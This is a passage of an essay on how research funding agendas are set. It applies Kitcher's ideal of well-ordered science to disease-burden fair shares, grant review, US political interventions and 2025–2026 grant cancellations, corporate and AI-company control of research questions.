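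Millum argues for giving extra weight to diseases that are worse for each patient. He uses a simple model in which each $1 million spent on a disease saves every patient with it one DALY. In one version, 75 patients each lose 40 DALYs to disease A, 25 patients each lose 20 to disease B, and a funder has $12 million. Dividing the money in proportion to each disease's burden gives about $10.3 million to A and saves about 814 DALYs in total. Giving all of it to A saves 900 and does more for the sickest patients.

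As Millum says, the model is too simple to settle the matter, because no real funder should put all its money into one disease. His general point is still persuasive, and Kitcher could accept it by putting severity-weighted DALYs into the formula, though someone would have to choose the weight, which Millum leaves open. But severity can't justify every departure from the principle. *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding* reports that melanoma, a deadly skin cancer, received 392 percent of its proportional share of the NIH's money for skin disease, while itching received 445 percent.

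Kitcher says too little about the condition that diseases be "comparably tractable". Suppose each doubling of the money for a disease removes the same number of percentage points from its burden. The good done by an extra dollar is then proportional to *kD*/*x*, where *D* is the burden, *x* is the money the disease already gets and *k* is its tractability. As with the reserve for open-ended research, the best division makes this quantity equal for every use of the money, so *x* should be proportional to *kD*. If all diseases are equally tractable, this is the fair-share principle. A disease with twice the burden of another but a third of its tractability should get two-thirds as much.

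If instead four times the money always yields twice the benefit, *x* should be proportional to the square of *kD*, which favours the diseases with the largest burdens. With equal tractability, malaria should then have received about 10 percent as much as cardiovascular disease in 2001, but it received 3 percent.

Low tractability might justify some of that shortfall, but Reiss and Kitcher have a good reply. Many poor people die of diseases for which treatments or vaccines already exist, often in places where health workers can't deliver them. Making a vaccine that survives without refrigeration may be difficult, but the problem is well defined and a solution would clearly be useful. Past neglect can also make a disease look less tractable, much as it worsened the prospects of a male pill in Kitcher's example.

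Wang also distinguishes tractability from cost. Scientists may know exactly how to proceed with a line of cancer research that needs very expensive radioactive materials. The value *k* in the formula can include cost if it measures progress per dollar, but funders rarely know *k* well enough to calculate exact shares.

### What counts as a disease

Wang's main objection concerns the Global Burden of Disease Study, the source of most DALY estimates. Its researchers assign each death or lost year of health to exactly one cause. If a hundred people die with both HIV and tuberculosis, all hundred deaths count under HIV, and none supports spending more on tuberculosis. The listed causes are mostly infections, injuries and failing organs. Poverty, poor schooling and smoking aren't included, because the listed causes already add up to 100 percent.

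Research on how to help people stop smoking could reduce lung cancer, oesophageal cancer and heart disease, but it doesn't belong to any one of them. If each disease has its own budget, the people in charge of each may leave this research to the others. Wang argues that the fair-share principle therefore favours drug research over public health research, and so neglects the social conditions that make disadvantaged people ill more often.

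Millum's partial answer is to divide the cost of smoking research among the diseases it could prevent. This solves the accounting problem, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to propose the research. A funder could provide one by setting a single budget for a group of related diseases and letting prevention research compete with treatment research for the money. The fair-share principle would still determine the size of that budget.

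Wang would go further and create several versions of the burden estimates, including one that lists social causes. This would change the fair shares, since lost years of health now attributed to lung cancer might be attributed to smoking or lack of education instead. Wang accepts that users would be making a value judgement when they chose which version to apply. Her other suggestion, a single category for rare diseases, should make no difference to a strict fair-share calculation, because the total burden is the same whether the diseases are listed together or separately. A combined category could only help by drawing attention to rare diseases.

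None of this justifies the existing distribution, and Wang doesn't claim that it does. She shares Kitcher's concern about the 10/90 gap and thinks even starting a discussion from the fair-share principle would probably make funding more equitable, provided the estimates included social causes.

### Whether ideal deliberators would choose it

Larroulet Philippi extends his doubts about knowing the ideal agenda to the fair-share principle. The deliberators might instead favour the people who are worst off, as Millum does. They might also decide that patients have an equal claim to help however difficult their disease is. Suppose two diseases cause the same burden, but progress against one costs three times as much, and a funder has $40 million. Under a rule of equal effort, each disease gets $20 million. Under a rule of equal expected results, the harder disease gets $30 million and the easier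 one $10 million. Someone who wanted the most health for the money would favour the easier one. Kitcher's description of the deliberators rules out none of these choices.

Reiss and Kitcher make this problem worse by calling the fair-share principle a necessary condition for well-ordered science whether or not one accepts Kitcher's account of the common good. If they are right, the principle doesn't depend on the deliberation, so its appeal isn't evidence that we can know the deliberation's result. If the principle does depend on the deliberation, Kitcher has to show that the deliberators would prefer it to the alternatives, and he hasn't. The health example therefore doesn't defend the ideal against the charge that nobody can know what the deliberators would decide, though it may still be a sound criticism of how funders divide their money.

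### How grant review loses sight of need

A funder that accepted the principle would still have trouble following it, because so much money goes to whichever proposals score best. More than 75 percent of the new research grants the NIH funded in 2017 were for projects that investigators had proposed themselves. Pierson and Millum (2021), in *Health Research Priority Setting*, examined the instructions that ten of the largest public and charitable funders gave their reviewers. All ten asked about scientific merit, the investigators and their institutions. None asked how many people had the disease, and Australia's medical research council told reviewers not to judge a study's significance by that number. Only Cancer Research UK appeared to consider how severe the disease was for each patient.

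Several funders mentioned the importance of the health problem, but in vague terms that left reviewers to decide what was important. All the funders relied on scientists, and only two also included patients. Funders could make up for this by setting aside money for neglected diseases, but Pierson and Millum found no evidence that these ten did so systematically. They examined only one stage of the process and may have missed unpublished instructions, so their results don't prove that the final distribution was unjust. The results do help explain why research shares barely moved while the burden of disease changed.

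Pierson and Millum read 100 successful NIH applications and found that 88 already named a population the work was most likely to help. Reviewers could use that information to judge who might benefit from a project, even when the research is at an early stage.

A method from child health research combines disease burden with tractability. Experts score each research option on whether it can answer its question, whether the result would work and reach people, how much disease it could prevent, and how it would affect equity. People outside research can then decide how much each criterion should count, which is close to Kitcher's division of labour between experts and citizens. The method was uncommon at the World Health Organization's headquarters, where it might be expected. Millum and colleagues cite a review of 2,145 research priorities that programmes there produced between 2002 and 2017,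 of which only 30 came from this method.

### How large a mismatch has to be

A fair share can reasonably be adjusted in many ways, so a small mismatch proves little. Diabetes received 142 percent of its fair share in 2001, and anyone who thought diabetes research was about one and a half times as promising as average could defend that amount.

Malaria research, by contrast, was underfunded even on assumptions that lower its fair share. Schroeder showed that value judgements built into the DALY could nearly double a condition's share of the burden. Even if malaria's true share was only half the 2001 figure, and malaria research was also only half as tractable as the average, its fair share of funding would still have been about $840 million, almost three times what it received. Extra weight for severity would increase the shortfall, as would a rule of equal effort or equal results.

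Newer figures also show a large mismatch. Pierson and Millum report that neglected diseases caused 13.5 percent of the world's DALYs but received substantially less than 2 percent of research funding in 2018. Even if their burden and tractability were each half as large, their fair share would be about 3.4 percent, still well above what they received. A mismatch this large is good evidence that the world's health research is badly ordered, even if we don't know which principle ideal deliberators would choose. It doesn't establish how much funding any disease should get or which funder should pay.

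Flory and Kitcher thought individual scientists in rich countries bore some of the responsibility and could, for example, switch from studying arthritis to studying infectious disease. A scientist who did so would still have to compete for a grant, and reviewers following their instructions would give little or no credit for the change.

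## Politicians' interventions in research funding

Congress funds the NIH and could tell it to follow disease burden more closely. Elected officials have intervened in research funding many times, though usually for other reasons. Kitcher's ideal gives mixed guidance about whether they should. He wants the research agenda to respond to everyone's needs, and senators, unlike grant reviewers, are at least elected. But he also wants those who choose the agenda to be well informed and to care about the people who would lose out. Senators have staff and can call witnesses, so they are better placed to become informed than the voters in Kitcher's vulgar democracy, but nothing obliges them to consult anyone before attacking a grant.

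Kitcher's procedure suggests asking of any intervention whether the people who decided understood the research, heard from those it would affect, and gave reasons. Real officials make mistakes that ideal deliberators wouldn't, so it also matters whether anyone could challenge the decision.

### The Golden Fleece

In March 1975 Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, began giving a monthly Golden Fleece award for wasteful public spending. The first went to the NSF for an $84,000 study of why people fall in love. Proxmire doubted that science could explain love, and added, "I don't want the answer." He gave 168 awards by the end of 1988, many for spending unrelated to research.

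Kitcher's ideal doesn't rule out Proxmire's reaction. If a question's significance depends on people's interests, a citizen may decide that the question doesn't interest her. But she should first learn what the study could yield, and Proxmire's publicity focused on how silly the research sounded and how much it cost.

In April 1975, Senator William Proxmire gave his Golden Fleece Award for wasteful spending to the agencies that had funded Ronald Hutchinson, a behavioural scientist in Michigan who studied aggression in animals, partly by measuring how monkeys clenched their jaws. NASA and the Navy had funded the work because they wanted to know how people would cope with long confinement in spacecraft and under the sea. Hutchinson sued for defamation. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection for speeches in Congress didn't cover a senator's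 newsletters and press releases, and that Hutchinson hadn't become a public figure by accepting public grants. Proxmire settled for $10,000. The ruling gave scientists a way to challenge false statements, but not accurate descriptions that made their research sound foolish.

In 2012, members of Congress and scientific organizations responded to Proxmire's Golden Fleece Award by creating the Golden Goose Award, for odd-sounding federally funded research that turned out to be valuable. One winner, John Eng, had found a hormone in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, that led to a diabetes drug. The award supplies information that Proxmire left out, but voters who know about such successes still can't tell whether a new odd-sounding proposal deserves funding.

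### The limit on political science

Ridicule does not change a research budget unless it frightens an agency, but Congress can also restrict research by law. In March 2013 the Senate accepted an amendment by Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, to that year's spending bill. The amendment barred the NSF from funding political science unless the agency's director certified that a project would promote national security or the country's economic interests. The political science programme cost about $10 million a year. The NSF cancelled its next competition for political science grants, and Congress let the restriction lapse in January 2014.

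Coburn argued that research on subjects such as public attitudes to the filibuster was unlikely to save lives or make the country more competitive. Judging a whole field also takes less technical knowledge than ranking its proposals. But the senators had a conflict of interest, because political scientists study senators. The amendment's test also gave no weight to citizens' interest in understanding how their government works, an interest that deliberators representing those citizens would probably have raised. The Senate adopted the amendment by voice vote, so there was no record of who supported it. In its favour, the restriction was a public law with a clear text and an end date, and its opponents got rid of it in less than a year by lobbying the legislators who had passed it.

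### Breast cancer research in the defence budget

Politicians also add research through earmarks, which are instructions from Congress to spend money on a named project or purpose. The National Breast Cancer Coalition, which patients and their allies founded in 1991, campaigned for an extra $300 million for research. Budget rules at the time prevented Congress from moving money from defence to domestic programmes, so Senator Tom Harkin and his colleagues put $210 million for breast cancer research into the defence budget for fiscal 1993. The military still runs the programme, which has received more than $4 billion from Congress.

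The programme meets some of Kitcher's conditions unusually well. Breast cancer survivors and other patient advocates sit on its review panels with scientists and vote on proposals. They learn about the science from the other panel members and can tell them what patients care about.

The decision to create it was less impressive, whatever its effect on how closely research funding matched disease burden. The campaigners had no reason to ask what people with other diseases needed, and the money came from the defence budget because it was available there. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best studied 53 diseases over 19 years and found that those with more advocacy gained more research money. Legislators learn from lobbying about the people who can organize it. Patients who die quickly or feel ashamed of their illness are less likely to lobby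 a senator, and patients in other countries rarely do.

### Grants cancelled since 2025

Cancelling a grant differs from any of these interventions because the researcher has already won the money and started work. Suppose a four-year trial costs $1 million a year and produces its results at the end. Rejecting it at the start saves $4 million, whereas cancelling it after three years saves only $1 million and wastes the $3 million already spent, along with the time of the patients who volunteered. A deliberator who would have rejected the trial could still reasonably want researchers to finish it.

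In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and what he called gender ideology. One required agencies to end "equity-related" grants as far as the law allowed. From February, the NIH issued guidance against funding DEI studies and other disfavoured topics, and it cancelled more than 1,700 grants within a few months, according to a court brief by the American Public Health Association (2025). The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Judgments of the United States District Court* (2025) put the value of the disputed grants at $783 million, which is less than 2 percent of the NIH's annual budget.

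The two sides described this research very differently. The Department of Justice quoted titles, including one on "Buddhism and HIV stigma in Thailand" and another on "anti-racist healing in nature". The Indiana Lawyer's *Supreme Court clears way for nearly $800M in cuts to NIH grants* reports that the challengers pointed to studies of heart health in the rural South, kidney disease, and whether traffic pollution contributes to dementia. Each side chose its examples to win a case, so neither list shows a typical cancelled grant. Quoting titles also has the weakness of Proxmire's method, which is that a title may not reveal why a study is useful. Stigma can keep people from getting tested for HIV, for instance, so a study of it may have an ordinary medical purpose.

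The NIH's stated reason was that such research relied on "artificial and non-scientific categories", gave low returns and did not improve health. These are the right kinds of consideration, since ideal deliberators would also want to know what a study could yield. But they would need to assess each study individually, and the government itself told the Supreme Court that the NIH had implemented "a uniform policy" across its grants. Only about a fifth of applications to the NIH succeed, so expert reviewers had usually preferred each of these projects to several others.

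The NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants in the spring of 2025. The grants were originally worth over $1 billion, some of which researchers had already spent. In form letters quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump*, the agency told universities that the awards were "not in alignment with current NSF priorities" and gave no explanation specific to the grant. The NSF had found candidates for cancellation "through keyword searches and analytics", and the judges thought it had probably looked for words such as "equity" and "diversity".

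FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes where some other candidates for termination came from. The records include messages from Zachary Terrell, who worked at the NSF with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body. They suggest that he used a list from the Florida governor's office and recommended ending grants from programmes that Congress had required. In May 2025 he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to terminate. In July 2026, before the records came out, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the White House was not involved in which NSF proposals got funding. After their release, a White House spokesperson said Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office.

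A keyword search is a poor way to find out what a study is about. In October 2024, staff of Senator Ted Cruz listed 3,483 NSF grants, worth about $2 billion, that they considered ideological. ProPublica found that the list included research on the evolution of mint plants, apparently because the proposal contained the words "diversify" and "female". Many scientists had used such language because their funders wanted it. Congress had told the NSF to consider whether projects would widen participation in science, and President Biden had ordered agencies to direct resources to underserved communities. Some of the scientists who lost grants in 2025 may have promised social benefits much as the physicists David Goodstein described promised material ones, and then lost their funding when the government began to favor different promises.

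### What the courts allowed

In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the NIH's grant terminations were "void and illegal" and ordered the agency to restore many of the grants. Waldman (2025), in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*, reports that Young called the directives arbitrary and also found racial discrimination.

In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (August 2025), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the order to restore the grants, which reversed much of the practical effect of Young's ruling. The majority reasoned that claims for grant money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. A different five-to-four majority left in place Young's decision against the guidance behind the terminations. Justice Amy Coney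 Barrett cast the deciding vote each time. Neither vote settled whether the NIH had treated the researchers reasonably.

Splitting these cases between two courts makes cancellations hard to contest. A researcher who wins a case against the guidance doesn't get her grant back. To recover the money, someone has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which generally awards money and can't order an agency to reinstate a grant. Barrett acknowledged that plaintiffs might have to bring the two cases one after the other. The contract is also usually between the agency and the university, so a scientist whose university won't sue may have no way to bring the claim herself.

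A constitutional argument has worked better. Researchers at the University of California claimed that three agencies, including the NSF, had violated their freedom of speech by cancelling their grants to suppress opinions. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this likely and kept in force an order to restore the grants cancelled over DEI. Following the Supreme Court's decision, it rejected the order covering grants cancelled by form letter without explanation. The lack of reasons, which matters a great deal to Kitcher's ideal, was therefore not enough to get those grants restored.

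The Ninth Circuit also said that a government can decide what a programme is for, or close it, but can't single out grants within it because it dislikes the views they express. This is close to the difference between choosing a question and dictating the answer. A government that stops paying for research on vaccine hesitancy is setting the agenda, even if it chooses badly, but one that cancels only the studies likely to embarrass it is interfering with the results. The line is hard to draw in practice. The judges treated "equity" as expressing a viewpoint, but researchers who study whether kidney disease is worse in some groups than in others are investigating a question, and the answer could disappoint them.

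The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal on November 16, 2026. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) notes that the justices gave no opinion and that the administration could try again after a final judgment. Reports differ on the amount at stake. Zinshteyn (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies*, puts it at roughly $1 billion, while Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) puts it at $150 million. The larger figure may include grants from agencies that the researchers later added to the case.

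The ruling covers researchers at one university system. The ACLU's *Salles v. National Institutes of Health* (2026), a proposed class action that seventeen researchers filed in September 2026, makes a similar argument about free speech. A judge in Massachusetts has also ruled that agencies can't end existing grants solely because of the president's current priorities. Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling* reports that she refused to suspend her judgment.

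### Political review of new grants

The administration also tried to change how agencies choose grants. On August 7, 2025, Trump issued an order called "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking", which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces. The order required agencies to have senior political appointees review new awards, to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory, and to write terms that would let the agencies end a grant when it no longer suited their priorities. At the NIH, institute directors had always made the final decisions, but they usually followed peer reviewers' scores closely.

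In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule to put this into practice. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (Van Deelen, 2026) explains that the rule would also limit federal money for publication fees and international collaboration. The Association of American Cancer Institutes' *Statement on Review of NIH Grants by Political Appointees* (2026) reports that 95 percent of nearly 500,000 public comments opposed the rule. Although this was a strong protest, it is a weak measure of public opinion because the commenters were self-selected and made up less than 0.2 percent of the population.

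Congress then delayed the rule until mid-December 2026 in a temporary spending law. In September, Trump reportedly asked his budget director, Russell Vought, to draft an order giving a board control over NIH grants. According to Rosenberg (2026), in *Collins Warns Trump Admin Against NIH Funding Shakeup*, the board would have included Vought and the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, and would have had to approve awards unanimously. Vought could therefore have blocked any NIH grant, and these grants total more than $35 billion a year. None of Kitcher's deliberators has such a veto, because they can vote if they don't reach agreement.

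Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee on spending, and Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, publicly objected to the plan. The White House dropped it within days, according to Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026). Lim, Everett and Talcott warned in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (2026) that it could return in another form. In November the NSF also abandoned a plan to adopt the proposed rule's requirements early.

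Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections but don't take control until January 2027. The delay to the budget office's rule ends before then, so as of early December the rule's immediate future depends on the outgoing Congress. The new Congress could use its spending laws to restrict political review, but Trump could veto them.

### Which elected officials speak for the public

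Defenders of political control have a serious argument that taxpayers pay for the research and can vote against a president but not against a review panel. In its application to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice argued that Congress had left grant decisions to the agencies' discretion, and accused judges of replacing the executive's policy judgments with their own. In *Gravy Train Ends*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, Stepman (2026) welcomed the fall in DEI-related NSF grants as the end of harmful and often illegal policies. Trump's order on grantmaking opens with the principle that every tax dollar "should improve American lives or advance American interests". Kitcher would want research to benefit people in other countries as well, but he too rejects the idea that it deserves public money just because scientists find it interesting.

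Biden's order also shows that the earlier agenda wasn't free of politics. Someone who thinks one president may tell agencies to favour research on underserved groups can't easily object in principle when the next president changes that priority. Sometimes only political pressure works. For example, the NIH did little about women's exclusion from clinical trials until Congress passed a law.

Scientists usually reply that experts should choose grants on merit. Rosenberg reports Murray's warning that any one appointee on the proposed board could block research on cancer or Alzheimer's without scientific grounds. The cancer institutes added that another layer of review would slow research down. These are good reasons to keep appointees away from individual proposals, but they don't show that scientists should also decide how to divide money between cancer and malaria. Peer reviewers mostly judge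 the quality of proposals and aren't asked to compare the needs behind them. Scientists who appeal to merit to defend the whole existing system are repeating the argument for the autonomy of science.

A better objection is that officials chose the cancellations quickly, often from words and lists, and generally without asking the researchers or patients what would be lost. A president's mandate to change priorities doesn't ensure that anyone in the government has read the grants. Congress at least debated its restriction on political science in public, and the breast cancer campaign brought patients into the discussion. The cancellations met Kitcher's conditions less well than either, even though a president elected by the whole country had ordered them.

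Winning an election also doesn't settle what the public wants from research. People choose a president on taxes, immigration and many other issues at once, so the 2024 result can't show whether most of them wanted to stop a study of kidney disease. Members of Congress had won elections too, and they opposed the president on several of these questions, including by rejecting his request to cut the NIH's budget by about 40 percent for fiscal 2026. Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that Congress's spending committees kept defending the NSF while its standing with the White House collapsed.

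If Keren is right that a community governs itself through the decisions it actually makes, a budget that Congress passed after public hearings deserves more respect than a list of grants in a private message. But a law can be ill-informed too, as the limit on political science was. The most defensible role for politicians is probably to decide in public how much each field or need should receive, after hearing from the people affected, and to let existing grants run to their end unless there is fraud or danger. Scientists would compete for money within priorities that voters could identify and later change. Politicians could still choose badly, but their mistakes would be easier to correct, because a new Congress can restore a budget but can't recover the missing measurements from a trial that stopped in 2025.

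## Corporate and private control of research agendas

Congress controls only a small part of American research money. Business provided 75 percent of the estimated $993 billion that the United States spent on research and development in 2024, and the federal government provided 19 percent, according to the National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026). The shares are very different for basic research.

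| Funder | All research and development | Basic research | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75% | 34% | about 85% |
| Federal government | 19% | 40% | about 12% |
| Universities, nonprofits, state and local governments | 6% | 26% | about 3% |

Development means turning existing knowledge into products and processes. The shares in the development column are rough estimates, calculated by subtracting research from each funder's total. Spending in 2024 was $668 billion on development and $145 billion on basic research, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from NCSES, the NSF's statistical centre. Philanthropy contributes comparatively little. Nonprofit organizations of all kinds provided about 2 percent of total R&D funding in 2023, according to the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2025).

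Companies' share of basic research funding rose from 21 percent in 2012 to 35 percent in 2023, while the federal share fell from 52 to 41 percent. Federal spending on basic research grew faster than inflation, but companies increased theirs more.

The 75 percent figure overstates the share of research questions that companies choose, because so much of their money goes into improving products they already sell. But development also determines which discoveries reach people. If a university laboratory finds a compound that kills a parasite and no company will pay for trials, patients won't benefit.

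### How companies influence the choice of questions

Patents help determine which projects will earn a drug company the most. A patent gives its owner a monopoly for 20 years from filing, which leaves about 14 years of sales after trials and approval. Reiss and Kitcher point out that this favours treatments a company can patent. One effective way to prevent Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found in poor rural parts of Latin America, is to keep dogs out of the house. Nobody can patent that, so no company has a reason to study how to persuade people to do it. Patents can also reward minor changes to existing drugs. Of the 78 drugs that American regulators approved in 2002, only 17 were new compounds.

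Companies also fund university research. They provide only about 5 percent of American academic research money, compared with the federal government's 55 percent, but they are more important in some fields. Reiss and Kitcher cite a 2003 estimate that 23 to 28 percent of academic biomedical researchers received industry funding. They trace part of this to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let universities own and license patents from government-funded work. The act addressed a real problem, because companies had licensed only 5 percent of the government's 30,000 patents, but it also gave universities a financial interest in questions that might lead to a product.

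In 2018 Alice Fabbri, Alexandra Lai, Quinn Grundy and Lisa Bero published a review of the evidence on industry sponsorship and research agendas in the American Journal of Public Health. Their systematic search found 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and showed that industry tended to favour questions about marketable products and activities. Ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their priorities. The other seven examined internal company documents and described how industries had reshaped whole fields by funding topics that helped their legal and political positions.

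This scoping review maps the evidence without combining it into one estimate, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. The comparisons of topics are also ambiguous, because a company may have changed what researchers studied or may have found researchers who already wanted to study what it liked. The documents are better evidence of intent, though they come mostly from industries whose records became public, often through lawsuits.

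The tobacco industry is the best-known case. Fernández Pinto, in *To Know or Better Not to* (2017), identifies five strategies in the industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking, and argues that others used the same strategies over global warming, pharmaceuticals and the 2008 financial crisis. In earlier work she described how tobacco companies funded favourable questions, recruited scientists whose assumptions suited them and obstructed research that might hurt them.

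A company can influence research priorities without paying for false results. Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists that emphasized exercise over diet in explaining obesity. The group disbanded in 2015 after the funding became widely known. Suppose sponsors pay for 30 sound studies of exercise while public funders pay for three on sugary drinks. An honest tutor briefing Kitcher's deliberators would have to say that scientists know more about exercise, and might add that it is the more promising field. By choosing which studies to fund, the sponsors would have influenced the deliberators' tutored preferences.

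### Working through the profit threshold

Reiss and Kitcher's test for neglect can be written as

*N* × *x* < $800 million,

where *N* is the number of potential sufferers and *x* is what the average sufferer could pay in a year. If 10 million people have a disease, each would have to pay $80 for a drug to reach the threshold. Their article gives $800, which is a misprint. The correct figure is still far too high for diseases that occur almost entirely among the poor, where they expect *x* to be below $10 and perhaps below $1.

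The measure is crude, as they acknowledge, because it compares one year's revenue with the whole cost of development, although a company can sell a drug for many years. Over 14 years, at a 10 percent annual cost of capital, 10 million patients would each need to pay about $11 a year to cover the development cost, before any manufacturing costs. Some patients whom the one-year test would count as too poor could pay that. If each patient paid $1 a year, the sales would be worth only about $74 million, so counting all 14 years does not remove the worst cases of neglect. The test also leaves out competition between projects. A company may pass over a profitable drug because a drug for high cholesterol would make more.

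They make a larger mistake about dengue fever. They say that each of the roughly 20,000 people afflicted would have to pay $40,000, but about 20,000 is the number who died of dengue in a year. A 2013 estimate in Nature put the number who fall ill at 96 million a year, which lowers the threshold to about $8 each. Large companies did take an interest in the disease. Mexico approved a dengue vaccine from Sanofi in 2015, and Indonesia approved one from Takeda in 2022. So the rule may be better than this application of it, since it correctly separates dengue, which also affects city dwellers with some money, from sleeping sickness, which mainly affects the rural poor.

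### Paying for neglected questions

The simplest remedy is an advance purchase commitment, in which governments or donors agree to buy a drug or vaccine at a set price if someone develops it. Reiss and Kitcher worry that companies won't trust governments to keep such a promise for as long as the research takes. Several companies may also race for the largest reward and duplicate one another's work while no one works on other diseases. The price has to cover the cost of tying up money for years, which by some estimates doubles the cost of development.

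The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed a Health Impact Fund, which would pay inventors in proportion to how much their drugs reduced the global burden of disease. Reiss and Kitcher like the aim, but object that there is no obvious source for the $45 billion to $90 billion a year Pogge estimates the fund would cost, and that companies would still ignore remedies they couldn't patent. The fund would also have to commit to a value for each health gain many years ahead, even if people's priorities later changed.

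Reiss and Kitcher's own reform starts with the patent system. Governments would gradually shorten patents, grant fewer of them, and watch what happened to innovation after each step. Companies would pay into a publicly regulated club that tested drugs independently. A new institute for global health, modelled on the NIH, would then fund research on the diseases of the poor, including work on housing or hygiene, and could use purchase commitments where they helped. Reiss and Kitcher estimate that wider use of generic drugs would save Americans nearly $65 billion a year at 2007 prices. Spending half of that on neglected diseases would provide more than $30 billion and still leave each American $110 better off.

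The package is politically clever, since it offers American patients something too. But it works only if shorter patents do little damage to useful innovation, and Reiss and Kitcher admit that few studies have tested this. It also assumes that Congress would send half the savings abroad when it could let voters keep all of them. The philosopher James Robert Brown would go further and have governments do all medical research. Reiss and Kitcher sensibly answer that nobody knows which system works best, so it is safer to change the present one in steps, and the same caution applies equally to their own proposal.

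Governments and donors have since tried several such incentives. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of childhood pneumonia. The commitment helped get vaccines to many children, but it did more for supply than for the research agenda because companies had already developed suitable vaccines or were close to doing so. The United States has rewarded finished work even more directly. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease has been able to receive a voucher for faster review of another drug, and it may sell the voucher. In 2014, Knight Therapeutics earned one for miltefosine, a leishmaniasis treatment that had been on sale in India for about a decade, and sold the voucher for $125 million.

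A prize for work not yet done is more likely to change what people study than a prize for finished work, but someone has to choose the problem. In 2014 the BBC presented six possible challenges for Britain's Longitude Prize, including dementia, paralysis and clean water, and the public voted for antibiotic resistance. Ten years later a Swedish team won £8 million for a quick test that shows which antibiotic will work on a urinary infection. The vote was better informed than Kitcher's vulgar democracy, because experts had prepared the options and a television programme had explained them. But it lacked mutual engagement, because people who voted for antibiotic resistance did not have to listen to anyone with paralysis.

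### Whether the ideal applies to commercial science

Fernández Pinto has argued that well-ordered science is a limited guide for commercialized research, because Kitcher pays too little attention to how commerce has changed the way science is organized. Kitcher's procedure would run into trouble with corporate research. Companies have no duty to follow the agenda that the deliberators choose, and tutors can't tell the deliberators about results that companies keep secret. The experts who forecast which projects will succeed may have industry funding, although Kitcher stipulates that they have no stake in the outcome. He does recognize a similar danger among voters. According to *¿Tomando seriamente a Dewey?* (Mattarollo 2022), he objects to vulgar democracy partly because people with private interests in research can easily manipulate the uninformed.

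Kitcher can reply that people may use an ideal to condemn an agenda they have no power to change, as he did when he told Longino that the ideal's supporters should resist privatization. He would be right that condemnation doesn't require that power, since a critic can show that malaria research is badly underfunded without knowing how to make a company pay for it. But most research money is already private, so advice to resist privatization gives little help to a health minister who has to decide whether to shorten patents, offer a prize or tax drug sales. Reiss and Kitcher's reform is more useful for such decisions, and it draws more on economics than on the imagined deliberation.

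Keren points out that people may spend their own money on the research they like, but this protects companies from public control less than it might seem to, because companies also depend on public help. The government grants and enforces their patents, which are monopolies, and they rely heavily on discoveries that taxpayers paid for. The public can attach conditions to that help without taking anyone's property.

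### AI companies

American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to the National Science Board, more than the NIH's entire 2025 budget. Most of that money went into making AI systems, but the companies that own them can now use them for research in other fields. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, treats this as a sign that AI has begun to act as a research assistant that can find its own approach to an open problem.

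OpenAI released many more mathematical results in October and November 2026. Mathematicians had posed the best-known problems long before, but the company decided which problems to pursue and which results to publish. Nobody outside a company can give a question to its internal model without the company's agreement, whether employees pick the problems, take them from mathematicians' lists or let the model choose.

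A company that wants to demonstrate its system's ability has good reason to prefer famous problems whose answers other people can check, and mathematics has plenty of these. A study of how to deliver vaccines in remote districts would need years of fieldwork and impress fewer customers. Still, Kitcher's deliberators would have little reason to object to the mathematical releases themselves. They may value knowledge for its own sake, anyone can use a published proof, and the company wasn't spending public research money.

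Who owns the systems matters more as they improve. Suppose companies spend $60 million on questions with commercial value, and public funders spend $40 million on all other questions. If a dollar buys the same amount of research everywhere, the publicly funded questions get 40 percent of the research. If the companies' own systems then make their research five times as productive, and nobody else can use those systems, the public share falls to about 12 percent (40 out of 340). A survey of spending would not show this shift, because no budget has changed.

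Jeannot fears a similar effect from the Genesis Mission, a programme that the US Department of Energy announced in late 2025. The programme connects supercomputers and AI systems across 17 national laboratories, with partners including Nvidia and OpenAI, and aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. Its priorities include energy, materials, biotechnology and nuclear security, but not climate science. Jeannot argues that research outside the programme will become slower, less visible and harder to fund, even if nobody forbids it. He also expects private partners to favour problems that suit computers and could make money.

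The climate example is better evidence of political control than of corporate control, since Jeannot attributes the omission to the administration's hostility to climate research. A later government could add climate science to the list, but it would have much less power over a company's private system. But AI companies sell access to many of their models, and a malaria researcher who buys it can ask her own questions. The danger is greatest if companies keep their strongest systems for themselves or charge more than public researchers can pay.

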